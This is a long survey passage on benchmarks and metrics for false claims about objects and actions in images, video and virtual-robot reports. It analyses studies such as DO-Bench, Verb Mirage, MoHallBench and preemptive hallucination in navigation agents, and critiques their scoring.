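A claim can be partly right. If a report describes a blue mug as red, only the colour is false. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams had to build systems that mark the exact characters that are wrong and classify each error as an invention, a wrong description of something real, misread text, a miscount or something else.

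The organisers scored the overlap between the system's marks and the annotators' with intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of characters that both marked by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark "red kettle" (10 characters, with the space) and the system marks only "kettle" (6), the IoU is 6/10, or 0.6. A separate score measures how well the system's confidence in each character tracks the annotators' agreement about it.

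The best systems averaged an IoU of 0.51 and a correlation of 0.58 across four languages, so automatic error marking is still unreliable. The ranking is also uncertain. When the organisers resampled the test set, the 95% interval for the top English team ran from first place to tenth. The scoring is also weak on answers without errors, which made up 15.5–25.5% of the test set, because a system gets a full score for marking nothing, whether or not it checked the image.

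Part of the test set consists of errors that people wrote on purpose. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, built the underlying dataset from 18,400 model answers and 1,600 human-written ones, of which 400 are originals and the rest are translations that people corrected. The test includes human-written errors because a collection of one model's mistakes goes out of date when the model does. Writers can also produce rare errors, such as miscounts, in whatever numbers the test needs.

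Annotators agreed with each other more about the human-written errors than about randomly chosen model answers. Ten models acting as detectors performed similarly on both kinds of data, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.92. But one detector, Gemma 3, labelled the human-written answers more accurately than those from any model, so planted errors may be somewhat easier to catch. Planted errors also can't be used to measure how often a model makes mistakes, because the writers decided how many to include.

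For a robot, the same method would mean taking saved frames, writing reports with known errors, and testing whether a checker finds them.

### DO-Bench: weak sight or a misleading hint

None of these scores shows why a model got an object wrong. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate two causes by changing one thing at a time within a scene. Each of their 124 scenes involves an out-of-place object that is present and an expected object that they have edited out. Each scene has ten test items, for a total of 1,240.

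In eight of the ten items, the image shows the full scene and only the wording changes. For the object that is present, the prompt starts out neutral and then falsely hints that the object isn't there, going from "I suspect" to "I believe" to "I am certain". The hints about the missing object get stronger in the same way. In the other two items, the question is neutral and the image is cropped, first to the object's surroundings and then to the object alone.

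Two scores summarise the results. PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the average percentage of present objects that the model denies in the two cropped views. PriorRobust measures resistance to the hints:

PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − ½(*A* + *B*))

*A* is the average height of the curve that plots the rate of wrong denials against hint strength, and *B* is the same for wrong confirmations. Suppose a model denies the present object in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of scenes at the four hint levels, and confirms the missing one in 5% at every level. Then *A* is 0.25, *B* is 0.05 and PriorRobust is 85.

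| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6% | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |

InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, scores higher than GPT-5.2 on PerceptionAbility, but probably not because of better perception. Every cropped view contains the object in question, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100. The test would need crops without the object to rule out a bias toward "yes".

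PriorRobust is more informative. Its name is misleading because the hints are statements in the prompt, not priors from training. The closest equivalent for a robot is a misleading log entry. Such an entry might lead a model with a low PriorRobust score to report that the mug is in the sink when the frame shows it on the counter.

In a further test on four InternVL2.5 models, cropping reduced wrong denials at every level of hint, and stronger hints increased them in every view. Better images would therefore help even when the log is misleading, but wouldn't eliminate its effect. Most of the scenes are synthetic, but Wang and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated the test on 50 real photographs.

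### Whether object hallucination is nearly solved

Yes-or-no questions about common objects in clear photographs are close to solved. In Neuhaus and Hein's tests, many models were right more than 90% of the time, both when the object was present and when it was absent. With the corrected answer key, 98.0% of the answers *SpecLook* gave from a single view were right, but these may be the easier questions because the system sends some others on for another check.

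Models' free-form descriptions have become much more accurate but still contain errors. In Hsu and colleagues' test, which used model captions of random COCO photographs, 28.2% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 asserted were counted as absent, compared with 5.7–8.9% for the four newer models. Some of the objects counted against the newer models will be real ones that COCO's annotators missed.

Much of the research still concerns the older models. In *From Suppression to Repair*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a new method for reducing object hallucination on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, all from 2023. Their results may not carry over to models that invent objects a third or a fifth as often.

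Models do much worse when objects are small, partly hidden or out of place, or when they have to keep track of several images. On DO-Bench, which includes out-of-place objects and false hints, three strong closed models reached only 85–89% accuracy. GPT-5.2's errors were mostly "no" answers about objects that were present. It missed about a fifth of these objects, while fewer than 3% of its "yes" answers were wrong.

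Handling several images at once is even harder for models. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on sets of two to ten images. Some contained small or half-hidden objects, and others lacked an object you would expect in the scene, such as a frying pan in a kitchen. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%, while the average was 36.1%.

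These scores aren't hallucination rates, because the questions also cover counting, attributes and positions, and many have more than two possible answers. Models often recognised that an object with a certain attribute appeared somewhere in the set but couldn't pick out the image that contained it. A robot's report has to match each claim to the right frame, because "the mug is in the sink" may be false in the first frame and true in the last.

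All the closed models in these two benchmarks have successors by now, so the current figures are probably better.

### Choosing a measure for a robot's frames

People usually point a camera at what they want to show. A robot's camera may capture only half of a mug, seen from above, behind the gripper and blurred by the arm's movement. None of the benchmarks here uses such frames, so a good score is weak evidence that a model will make few false claims about what a robot's camera shows.

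The main measure should be what share of the object claims asserted in the robot's actual reports are false, because people will act on those claims. This is CHAIRᵢ with three fixes: a vocabulary specific to the robot's kitchen, separate counts for hedged and negated mentions, and a count of important objects the report left out.

The evaluator should also check each object claim against the saved frames. If a kettle hid a mug in every frame, a model that reported the mug must have guessed.

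As a second test, POPE-style questions about the same frames can show what the model gets wrong when asked directly about an object. The absent objects should be ones you would expect in a kitchen, like a sponge by the sink. The model should be allowed to answer "can't tell", which may be the only correct answer for a badly blurred frame. Neuhaus and Hein removed ambiguous cases from their benchmark, but a robot will still encounter them. If the rate of "yes" answers about absent objects rises with blur, the model is guessing when it can't see.

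Labelling thousands of frames by hand is slow. Li and colleagues showed that the questions can be built from the labels of an automatic segmentation tool instead. Three models ranked in the same order as they did with human labels, although MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial questions dropped from 71.4% to 62.7%. On a robot, the tool may fail on the same blurred frames as the model, so people should label those frames, or the evaluator should take the objects' positions from a simulator.

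Results should be broken down by blur, occlusion and camera angle, because a low pooled rate can hide a high rate in one condition. Suppose 2% of object claims are false on sharp frames and 20% on blurred ones, and a tenth of the claims concern blurred frames. The pooled rate is only 3.8%, but the blurred frames may be the only ones that show where a robot put a mug, since frames blur while its arm is moving.

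## Measuring false claims about actions in images and video

A model can recognise a cup without correctly identifying what somebody is doing with it. Tests of action claims therefore try to keep the objects the same and change only the action, so that recognising the cup isn't enough to pass.

### Verb Mirage: same object, different verb

*Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds such a test from HICO, a collection of 47,000 photographs labelled with 600 verb-object combinations. If a photograph shows someone holding a cup, the model has to answer "Is someone holding a cup?" and a second question about a common action with cups that isn't happening, such as "Is someone washing a cup?" Another version leaves the object out of the question. The test also includes multiple-choice questions, each with one verb that fits the photograph and three that don't.

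These are the results for four of the models on yes-or-no questions that name the object. Wang and colleagues don't list the last column, but it can be calculated from the other three.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | "Yes" to absent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.2% | 41.0% | 97.4% | 71% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.2% | 44.9% | 96.6% | 60% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75.5% | 58.4% | 93.8% | 34% |
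| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 80.9% | 66.8% | 85.4% | 21% |

The same arithmetic shows that "yes" was the right answer to only about a third of the questions. A model that always output "no" would have been right about two-thirds of the time, more often than LLaVA-1.5 or Molmo.

The mix of "yes" and "no" answers also exaggerates the gap between objects and verbs. In the AAAI 2026 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues compared models' verb scores with the same models' scores on POPE, which asks about objects. The F1 scores were 82–88% for objects and 61–74% for verbs. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, scored 88.4% and 72.0%. But F1 rises with the share of questions whose right answer is "yes", which is half in POPE and lower in the verb test. If it had been half in both tests and Qwen2-VL had made errors at the same rates, its verb F1 would have been about 82%, so most of its 16-point gap comes from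 the mix. The remaining 6 points are hard to interpret because the two tests also choose their absent items differently.

Five verbs (hold, ride, sit on, straddle and carry) make up half of the verb labels in the HICO dataset. Models tended to accept common verbs when the action was absent and to reject rare verbs when the action was present.

Two of the checks are relevant to robots. When Wang and colleagues covered the photographs in black and white specks, Qwen-VL-Chat's multiple-choice accuracy dropped from 54.6% to 34.0%. The noise also changed models' answers about verbs more than those about objects in the same photographs. The other check used Charades-Ego, which has videos of the same actor doing the same thing, filmed by an ordinary camera and by one the actor wears. Three models were 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate on the first-person view. Qwen2-VL's drop came almost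 entirely from missing real actions, as its recall fell from 72.3% to 59.1% while its precision stayed at about 60%. The other two models' precision dropped by 3 to 5 points.

### Why fixes for object hallucination did little for verbs

Wang and colleagues then applied six existing methods for reducing hallucination to LLaVA-1.5, along with one of their own.

| Method | Yes-or-no accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
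|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| OPERA | 42.5% | 57.3% |
| VCD | 52.4% | 54.3% |
| Nullu | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Octopus | 52.1% | 46.6% |
| REVERIE | 40.7% | 37.9% |
| HaloQuest | 70.6% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on verbs | 78.5% | 61.7% |

OPERA changes how the model selects words so that it relies less on a few summarising words in its own text and more on the image. This doesn't help if the model is already attending to the image. On questions whose correct answer was "no", LLaVA-1.5 gave the image more attention when it wrongly answered "yes" than when it answered correctly.

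VCD runs the model on the real image and on a distorted copy, then favours the words that depend on the real one. This is meant to remove what the model would have said without seeing the image properly. But when Wang and colleagues examined 20,000 samples from Qwen-VL, VCD had left the word probabilities unchanged in 18,600 of them, so it could not have corrected any errors in those samples. They take this as a sign that the model relies heavily on language priors for verbs.

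Nullu is designed to find the directions in a model's internal activity that separate truthful answers from hallucinated ones, and to suppress the hallucinated side. Because it failed, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model does not reliably separate the two for verbs. The other three methods involve extra training, but mostly on material about objects.

HaloQuest is the exception, at least on yes-or-no questions, where it added 18 points. But it slightly lowered multiple-choice accuracy, so it probably made the model more willing to say "no" without making it better at recognising actions. Wang and colleagues' own method, which trains the model on 60,000 examples from action datasets, added 26 points on yes-or-no questions but only 4 on multiple choice, so much of its gain may also come from the model saying "no" more readily.

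LLaVA-1.5 may distinguish present actions from absent ones better than its answers suggest. Wang and colleagues ranked photographs by the probability the model gave to "yes", and this ranking reached a mean average precision of 68.4, compared with 60.5 for CLIP, an image-recognition model, fine-tuned on HICO itself. The ranking was reasonable, but the model's threshold for answering "yes" was much too low.

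### MoHallBench: three reasons to expect an action

A still image can't show whether an action was completed, so later tests use video. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, MHBench compares real actions with opposite or unfinished ones, EventHallusion uses rare events, and UNSCENE asks about actions that would suit the setting. They object that these earlier benchmarks don't separate the reasons why a model invents an action.

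Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, try to do so with 11,306 clips and 40,493 questions. The average clip lasts 8.3 seconds. They test three sources of error:

- Co-occurrence: the absent action usually goes with an object, a place or another action in the clip.
- Expected outcome: the clip shows the start of an action and stops before the end.
- Similarity: the absent action means or looks nearly the same as the one in the clip.

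To find actions that usually go together with objects, they counted labels in Charades, a dataset of people doing everyday things at home. The first formula gives the share of an object's labelled uses that involve a particular verb:

*P*(*v* | *o*) = *N*(*o*, *v*) / Σ *N*(*o*, *v*′)

*N*(*o*, *v*) is the number of times verb *v* occurs with object *o*, and the sum runs over every verb that occurs with that object. But people hold and take almost everything, so a high share may reveal nothing about the object. The second formula, pointwise mutual information (PMI), corrects for this:

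PMI(*o*, *v*) = log [*P*(*v* | *o*) / *P*(*v*)]

*P*(*v*) is how common the verb is overall. A PMI above zero means the verb is more common with this object than in general.

Drinking makes up 25.4% of what people in Charades do with a cup, glass or bottle, and its PMI of 4.43 means it is about 84 times as common with these objects as it is overall. "Drinking from a glass" is therefore a good absent action to ask about when somebody in a clip only washes a glass. The absent actions in this part of the test all have a high *P*(*v* | *o*) and a positive PMI, while the actions that happen come from the less common half of actions for that object. A model that always guesses the usual action will get both kinds of question wrong.

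The same formulas work for actions and places, such as cooking in a kitchen. For sequences, Chen and colleagues count which action comes before or after another. After taking a cup from somewhere, people put it down in 59% of cases and drank from it in 41%, though this is based on only 37 cases. Chen and colleagues then cut the clip to leave out the usual next or previous action.

The clips for expected outcomes come from 11 sports, including diving, pole vault and javelin. Each clip ends just before the landing, the entry into the water or the release. A robot version would show a gripper carrying a mug towards a sink and end with the mug still in the air.

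The similarity test covers actions with similar meanings and clips with similar appearance. For meaning, GPT-5.4 sorted 500 actions into a hierarchy, and the questions swap actions from the same smallest group, such as CPR and the Heimlich manoeuvre. For appearance, the questions use two clips from one video, only one of which contains the action.

### How the pairs work

Most of the test consists of paired clips, one with the action and one without it. The model answers two opposite questions about each clip, which is meant to cancel out any bias toward answering yes. For a dive, the questions would be "Does the video show someone entering the water?" and "Does the video show no one entering the water?"

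Here is how often InternVL3-8B, an open model, gave the right answer on the sports clips:

| Question | Full clip | Clip with the outcome cut |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the video show …?" | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| "Does the video show no one …?" | 99.6% | 10.4% |
| Average | 99.8% | 5.6% |

When asked the plain question about clips with the outcome removed, the model reported the outcome as present 99.2% of the time. It would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on full clips.

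Chen and colleagues combine the two columns in a measure called Q-PairAcc:

Q-PairAcc = pairs with both clips answered correctly / all pairs

Each pair counts once for each wording. The written definition could also mean answering both wordings correctly for one clip, but that reading doesn't fit the published figures. InternVL3-8B scores 5.5%. Random guessing would score 25%, and always answering "yes" would score zero.

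Consistency is how often a model gives opposite answers to the two opposite questions. InternVL3-8B did so 94.5% of the time, so its errors don't come from a habit of saying "yes". It said that the landing was in the video and denied that it was missing. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scores much higher on cut clips, at 48.7%, but its consistency is only 9.1%. It mostly said "yes" to both questions, which guaranteed that it would be right about half the time. Its pair score is 6.8%.

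On the sports clips, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-Video and Molmo-2 answered "no" to reversed questions such as "Does the video show no one landing?" at least 99.9% of the time, whatever the clip contained, perhaps because the questions are odd English. For these models, half of the test measures little more than their response to the wording.

### Asking about an outcome and asking for a description

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to describe the cut clips in their own words, and counted the descriptions that included the missing outcome. These are the results for five of the ten models:

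| Model | Right with outcome shown | Right with outcome cut | Both clips right | Descriptions that invent the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 99.8% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 66.2% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 99.7% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.7% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 57.0% |
| Perception-LM-8B | 83.4% | 37.4% | 22.3% | 53.7% |
| Tarsier2-7B | 98.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% | 5.7% |

Tarsier2 has the best pair score of the ten models, but at 29.1% it is barely above chance. Only 5.7% of its descriptions contain an invented outcome. The ranking of the other models also differs between the two measures. Perception-LM gets three times as many pairs right as LLaVA-Video, but its free-form descriptions contain invented outcomes more often.

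The results differ partly because a question, like HalluWorld's probes, raises a point that a free description may leave out. The reversed wording also lowers Tarsier2's pair score. On the plain question alone, Tarsier2 correctly rejected 47.7% of the missing outcomes, compared with 12.4% on the reversed one.

The low rate for descriptions could also understate hallucination. A description that stops early can't contain an invented ending, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much the descriptions left out. They counted as a hallucination any description containing a phrase for the missing outcome. A language model judged the rest and counted unclear cases as free of hallucination.

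A robot's report is closer to a description than to an answer. But if someone reads the report and then asks "Did the mug land in the sink?", the result for questions is more relevant, so an evaluator needs results for both descriptions and questions.

The severity of the errors on sports videos is also debatable. If a video ends with a diver in mid-air, a model that reports the diver entering the water is describing something the video doesn't show, but the diver almost certainly did enter the water. A mug in a robot's gripper is much less certain to reach the sink, so a model that fills in endings the same way would make more false claims about what robots did, especially robots that fail often.

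All ten models are open and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the scores don't carry over to the largest models. The models did worst on expected outcomes. On the other parts of the test, the best pair scores ranged from 34.8% for actions that usually follow one another to 63.1% for actions that suit the place.

### What made the errors more common

Chen and colleagues then took one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and varied how strongly each clip suggested the absent action.

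The first analysis, on objects, sorted the absent actions into four groups by *P*(*v* | *o*), the probability of the action given the object. The model was right about 57.3% of the actions in the group with the weakest priors, then 55.2%, 25.0% and finally 22.9% in the group with the strongest. Judging by the percentages, each group was probably small, so only the large drop between the second and third groups means much. Accuracy also fell for places (from 66.2% to 48.6%) and for sequences (from 40.8% to 18.4%).

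These comparisons use different clips for weak and strong priors, and the clips may differ in other ways. The test on dives is better controlled because it cuts dives at successive points. Here is how often the model was right that the diver hadn't entered the water:

| Share of the dive shown | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.4% | 54.2% | 27.6% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

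At 30%, the diver is still taking off, but when asked the plain question, the model reported an entry into the water about 86% of the time.

PMI had a less obvious effect. Among actions that were common for an object, the model was right about 67.3% of those with a high PMI, 21.9% of those in the middle and 30.3% of those with a low one. So it was better at rejecting actions specific to an object than everyday actions like picking up and putting down. Chen and colleagues suggest that a specific action may need stronger visual confirmation, while an everyday one seems to fit almost any scene. This agrees with Verb Mirage, where models accepted absent actions more often when the verb was common. This is a problem for robot reports, which consist largely of picking things up and putting them down.

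Similar-looking clips were even harder for the model. Accuracy on absent actions fell from 61.5% for the least similar pairs of clips to 12.5% for the most similar. The model also did better at telling actions apart when their meanings were less closely related. Accuracy was 40.9% when both actions came from the same smallest group and 83.7% when they came from neighbouring groups.

More frames didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B between 2 and 128 frames per clip for the questions about objects:

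| Frames | Right about present actions | Right about absent actions | Both clips right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9% | 73.8% | 17.5% |
| 8 | 68.0% | 56.5% | 33.9% |
| 32 | 74.5% | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| 128 | 76.4% | 43.9% | 30.3% |

With more frames, the model recognised more of the actions that happened, but it also accepted more of those that didn't. An engineer who asked only about actions that happened would conclude that 128 frames were best.

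### First-person video, and whether actions are harder than objects

The clips in MoHallBench mostly show a person from outside. A robot's camera is more like one worn by a person, where hands hide objects and the view keeps moving. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,000 questions about 1,400 first-person videos, most between 30 seconds and 5 minutes long. People answered 86.1% of the questions correctly, while the best model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered 59.4% correctly.

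Three of the six tasks allow a rough comparison between objects and actions:

- Objects: a question replaces an object in the video with a plausible one that isn't there.
- Hand-object interaction: a question replaces an action with a contrasting one, such as throwing something instead of picking it up.
- Temporal reasoning: a question asks whether one event came before or after another.

| | Objects | Hand-object interaction | Temporal reasoning |
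|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.4% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 66.7% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| InternVideo2.5 | 60.8% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 58.5% | 62.9% | 67.5% |

GPT-4o did best on objects, then actions, then the order of events, as expected, but InternVideo2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision did not follow this pattern. Five of the 11 models did better on interaction than on objects, and LLaVA-OneVision did best on order.

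GPT-4o's 47.5% may also be a mistake. Seth and colleagues separately report each model's score on questions that manipulate the order of events. For the nine other models in both sets of results, this score is identical to the one for temporal reasoning, but GPT-4o's is 59.7%.

The object questions also depend on recognising actions. One example is "Did the person peel the potato with a knife?" A model could recognise every object in the video and still answer wrongly because it misidentified what the person did. So this benchmark can't establish that objects are generally harder than actions. But it is good evidence against assuming that actions are harder for every model, so anyone choosing a model for a robot would have to measure both.

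All of these models are old by now, and so are those in Verb Mirage.

### Newer models

*VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on a task much closer to writing a report. Five models described 500 videos, ranging from 4 seconds to 90 minutes, and annotators checked every sentence. In the average description by Gemini 3 Flash, 24.1% of the sentences contained an error. The figure was 26.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 44.9% for the worst model, video-SALMONN 2+. About nine in ten of Gemini's descriptions contained at least one false sentence.

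These figures cover errors of every kind, including wrong colours and positions, but a substantial part of the errors involved actions, the order of events or the number of repetitions. A sentence counts as false if any detail in it is wrong, so the share of individual claims that are false would be lower. Agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.50 before Kim and colleagues settled the disputed cases.

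They then asked models to find the false sentences in the finished descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an F1 of 41.7%. A checker that marked every sentence as false would probably score about as well, because about a third of the sentences in an average description were false. Gemini's F1 on its own descriptions was only 21.9%.

Larger models in the same family found more of the false sentences, but the improvement was greater for errors visible in a single frame than for errors about actions, order and changes over time. Raising the frame rate for Qwen3-VL-32B from 1 to 10 frames per second did not consistently improve its results. This agrees with the frame test in MoHallBench, although that test used a model a quarter of the size.

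In *MotionHalluc*, another test of newer models, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model can tell the direction of a difference between two movements. They show the model videos of two people doing the same fitness exercise, along with an instruction such as "bend your legs more". The model has to decide whether following the instruction would make the first person's movement more like the second's. They then swap the videos but keep the instruction, so the instruction becomes wrong.

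| Model | Original order | Videos swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.5% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 90.1% | 38.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.4% | 1.9% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the models answer based on whether the instruction sounds sensible instead of comparing the movements. A bias toward answering "yes" would produce the same pattern, since "yes" is correct in the original order and "no" after the swap. Either way, a score above 90% on the original videos is little evidence that the model compared the movements.

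Measurements helped much more than hints did. Guo and colleagues reconstructed each person's skeleton from the video, calculated the relevant joint angles and distances, and gave the numbers to the model. Gemini 3 Flash then scored 81.8% in the original order and 83.5% after the swap. Across all the tasks in the benchmark, Qwen3.5-plus improved from 71.3% to 83.7% with the measurements, but scored 70.8% when told only which body parts to look at.

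An engineer could give a model a robot's recorded joint angles without reconstructing anything from video. The angles would help the model tell whether the robot is raising or lowering its arm, but not whether its gripper is holding anything.

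## Testing what a model says the agent has done

Those tests mostly used videos of people, but a robot's report covers its own work, which may take dozens of steps. The first studies of such reports used virtual robots, because a simulator can record every object and step.

### Summaries of a virtual robot's chores

ALFRED is a dataset for training virtual robots to follow household instructions. A planning program worked out how the robot could do each chore, and people then watched videos of the robot and described what it did, both in one sentence and step by step. In *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language*, DeChant and Bauer (2022) instead treated the one-sentence descriptions as summaries of what the robot had done and trained models to write them.

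Some models received the planner's text and others received frames from the robot's camera. For each kind of input, DeChant and Bauer read 50 of the summaries and counted four kinds of error: the wrong main action, the wrong object (or number of objects), the wrong place, and extra details the input didn't support.

| Input | No errors | Action | Object | Place | Extra details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
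| Planner's text | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Frames | 38% | 4% | 26% | 22% | 4% |
| Frames, converted to a plan first | 54% | 10% | 8% | 38% | 4% |
| Frames and planner's text | 56% | 4% | 14% | 34% | 0% |

With frames alone, 13 of the 50 summaries named the wrong object and only two the wrong action. (The row doesn't quite add up. 31 summaries contained an error, but the four error columns account for 28 at most. Even if the other three were all action errors, object errors would still be more than twice as common.)

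These models reported actions more reliably than objects. But the chores don't vary much, as DeChant and Bauer acknowledge, so a model can often guess the main action, while it has many more objects to choose from. A one-sentence summary also has little room for invented steps. When DeChant and Bauer had models expand the planner's text into step-by-step descriptions, the models filled the gaps with plausible details that were often wrong.

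The 98% figure for the planner's text also depends on the robot's actions going as planned, as they do in the simulator. DeChant and Bauer warn that a real robot's plan records only what it intended to do. A model summarising the mug robot's plan would report that the mug was in the sink, whether or not the robot put it there.

### Questions about objects, actions and order

DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023), in *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, trained a single model both to summarise episodes and to answer questions about them. They reran the ALFRED episodes in the simulator and logged which objects came into view. A program then turned the logs and descriptions into 486,704 training questions and about 19,000 for each of two test sets. There are nine types of question, which fall into three groups:

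- Objects: "Was there a fork?" or "Was there an egg or an apple?"
- Actions: "Did you slice the apple or wash the apple?"
- Order: what the robot did just before or just after a given action.

A model could answer some of these questions from the usual pattern of the chores, without using the video. To measure this, DeChant and colleagues trained another version that received the same irrelevant frames for every episode. The results below are for rooms that were not in the training data. The questions about actions and order are the simply worded ones.

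| Task | Real frames | Irrelevant frames |
|---|---|---|
| Object, yes or no | 90.7% | 63.6% |
| Action, yes or no | 89.2% | 53.3% |
| Action, either/or | 92.3% | 53.5% |
| What happened just before | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| What happened just after | 81.5% | 34.9% |
| Long summary, completely correct | 47.5% | 0.0% |

The model did about equally well on yes-or-no questions about objects and actions. In rooms it had trained on, it scored 97.5% on actions and 95.4% on objects.

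DeChant and colleagues also tried asking whether one action happened at any point before another, but dropped the question because the version given irrelevant frames answered more than 80% correctly. Chores have a natural order, so a model can correctly answer that a robot picked up an apple before putting it down without being shown either action. An evaluator testing a robot's account of the order of events should also run the test with irrelevant frames.

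In the long summaries, which list every main step, 94.5% of the words appeared in the reference, but fewer than half of the summaries matched it completely. Some mismatches were harmless, such as "go to the counter" instead of "go to the apple" when the apple was on the counter. Others were real errors, most often about small objects.

In one episode the robot moved a book, and the model called it a pen in both summaries and in an answer about the order of events. Such repetition was common. When the model left an object out of its answer to a simple "just after" question, it also left that object out of the long summary 72.5% of the time. The same model may therefore repeat an error when asked a follow-up question.

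Finally, they asked one trained model about things that the robot had never done. Fifty questions were about chores outside the dataset, such as watering the plants, and fifty were absurd, such as "Did you learn German?" In unfamiliar rooms, the model wrongly answered "yes" to 14% of the chore questions and 24% of the absurd ones. In familiar rooms it did worse, at 17% and 36%.

### Preemptive hallucination

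In all of these tests, the model described the robot's work after the robot had finished. Dorbala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that models described moves the robot had not yet had a chance to make, in *Improving Zero-Shot ObjectNav with Generative Communication*.

Their ground agent is a simulated wheeled robot that has to find an object, such as a pepper shaker, in one of 100 simulated rooms. An overhead agent, which is a fixed camera 7.25 metres up, has the target in view. GPT-4-turbo writes the words of both agents. Each step has two phases:

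1. The agents talk for one, three or five exchanges. The overhead agent asks about the surroundings and the ground agent answers from its own camera image. The robot can't move during this phase.
2. A model reads the conversation and recommends one action: move 25 cm forwards or back, turn 90 degrees left or right, or do nothing.

In one version, the ground agent always takes the recommended action. In another, a model first receives the ground agent's image and the recommended action, then answers "yes" or "no" to following it. If the answer is "no", the model chooses an action itself. Each episode allows ten actions, so the ground agent can travel at most 2.5 metres.

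In many conversations, one of the agents talked as if the robot had already moved before it had, for example by claiming that it had entered a room. Dorbala and colleagues call this preemptive hallucination. "I will turn right" doesn't count, because it is a claim about a planned action.

To measure it, they had GPT-4 read each conversation and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it contained such a claim. The preemptive rate is

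*H*ₚₑ = (1/*N*) Σ (*L*ᵢ / *k*)

where *N* is the number of episodes, *k* is the number of steps in an episode, and *L*ᵢ is the number of conversations in episode *i* that got a "yes". In other words, it is the share of conversations with at least one invented move.

Their second measure, the ghost-object rate, is meant to capture mentions of objects that aren't in the environment. They describe it as the overlap between the dialogue and a vocabulary of objects that are there, but by that description a higher score would mean fewer ghost objects. Sharma's (2024) dissertation, *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception Through Environment Prediction*, which includes the same experiment, clarifies that the rate is 100% minus the overlap.

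These are the results. An episode counts as a success if the robot gets close enough to the target at any point.

| Exchanges | Ground agent | Success | Preemptive rate | Ghost-object rate | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts alone | 22% | – | – | – |
| 1 | Obeys | 19% | 48.2% | 34.55% | 100% |
| 1 | May decline | 26% | 34.55% | 42.51% | 23.2% |
| 3 | Obeys | 19% | 77.9% | 32.73% | 100% |
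| 3 | May decline | 24% | 78.0% | 34.55% | 22.8% |
| 5 | Obeys | 9% | 81.6% | 32.73% | 100% |
| 5 | May decline | 32% | 80.7% | 32.73% | 18.9% |

The paper's figures for a single exchange with an agent that may decline are probably wrong. The conversation works the same way whether or not the agent has to obey, so the preemptive rates should be similar in both cases, as they are with three and five exchanges. Sharma gives 50.5% for the preemptive rate and 34.55% for ghost objects, which fits much better. In the paper, the ghost-object figure seems to be in the wrong column.

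### Does the model invent moves more often than objects?

Dorbala and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 describes images consistently but hallucinates much more about moves, and that this gets worse in longer conversations. Their numbers don't really support either comparison.

The preemptive rate counts a conversation as hallucinated if it contains at least one invented move. The ghost-object rate is some kind of average overlap, so the two rates have different denominators. Suppose a third of the objects mentioned were absent and each conversation mentioned five objects. If the errors were independent, about 87% of conversations would contain a ghost object, more than the share that contained an invented move.

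It isn't clear that a third of the objects mentioned were absent, though, because neither the paper nor the dissertation explains what the overlap is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all the nouns in the dialogue, words like "corner" might count as absent objects. All six values in the dissertation are either 32.73% or 34.55%, which are 18/55 and 19/55. An average over hundreds of conversations would be unlikely to keep producing the same two fractions, so the measure may come from a single list of 55 words. In that case, a steady rate would be weak evidence of how often the model invented objects.

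When Dorbala and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real robot, the overhead model mistook light reflected on the floor for white tables.

A longer conversation has more chances to include an invented move. If each exchange independently had a 48.2% chance of containing one, the rate for five exchanges would be about 96%, above the measured 81.6%. So the higher rate in longer conversations doesn't show that the model became more likely to invent a move as the conversation went on.

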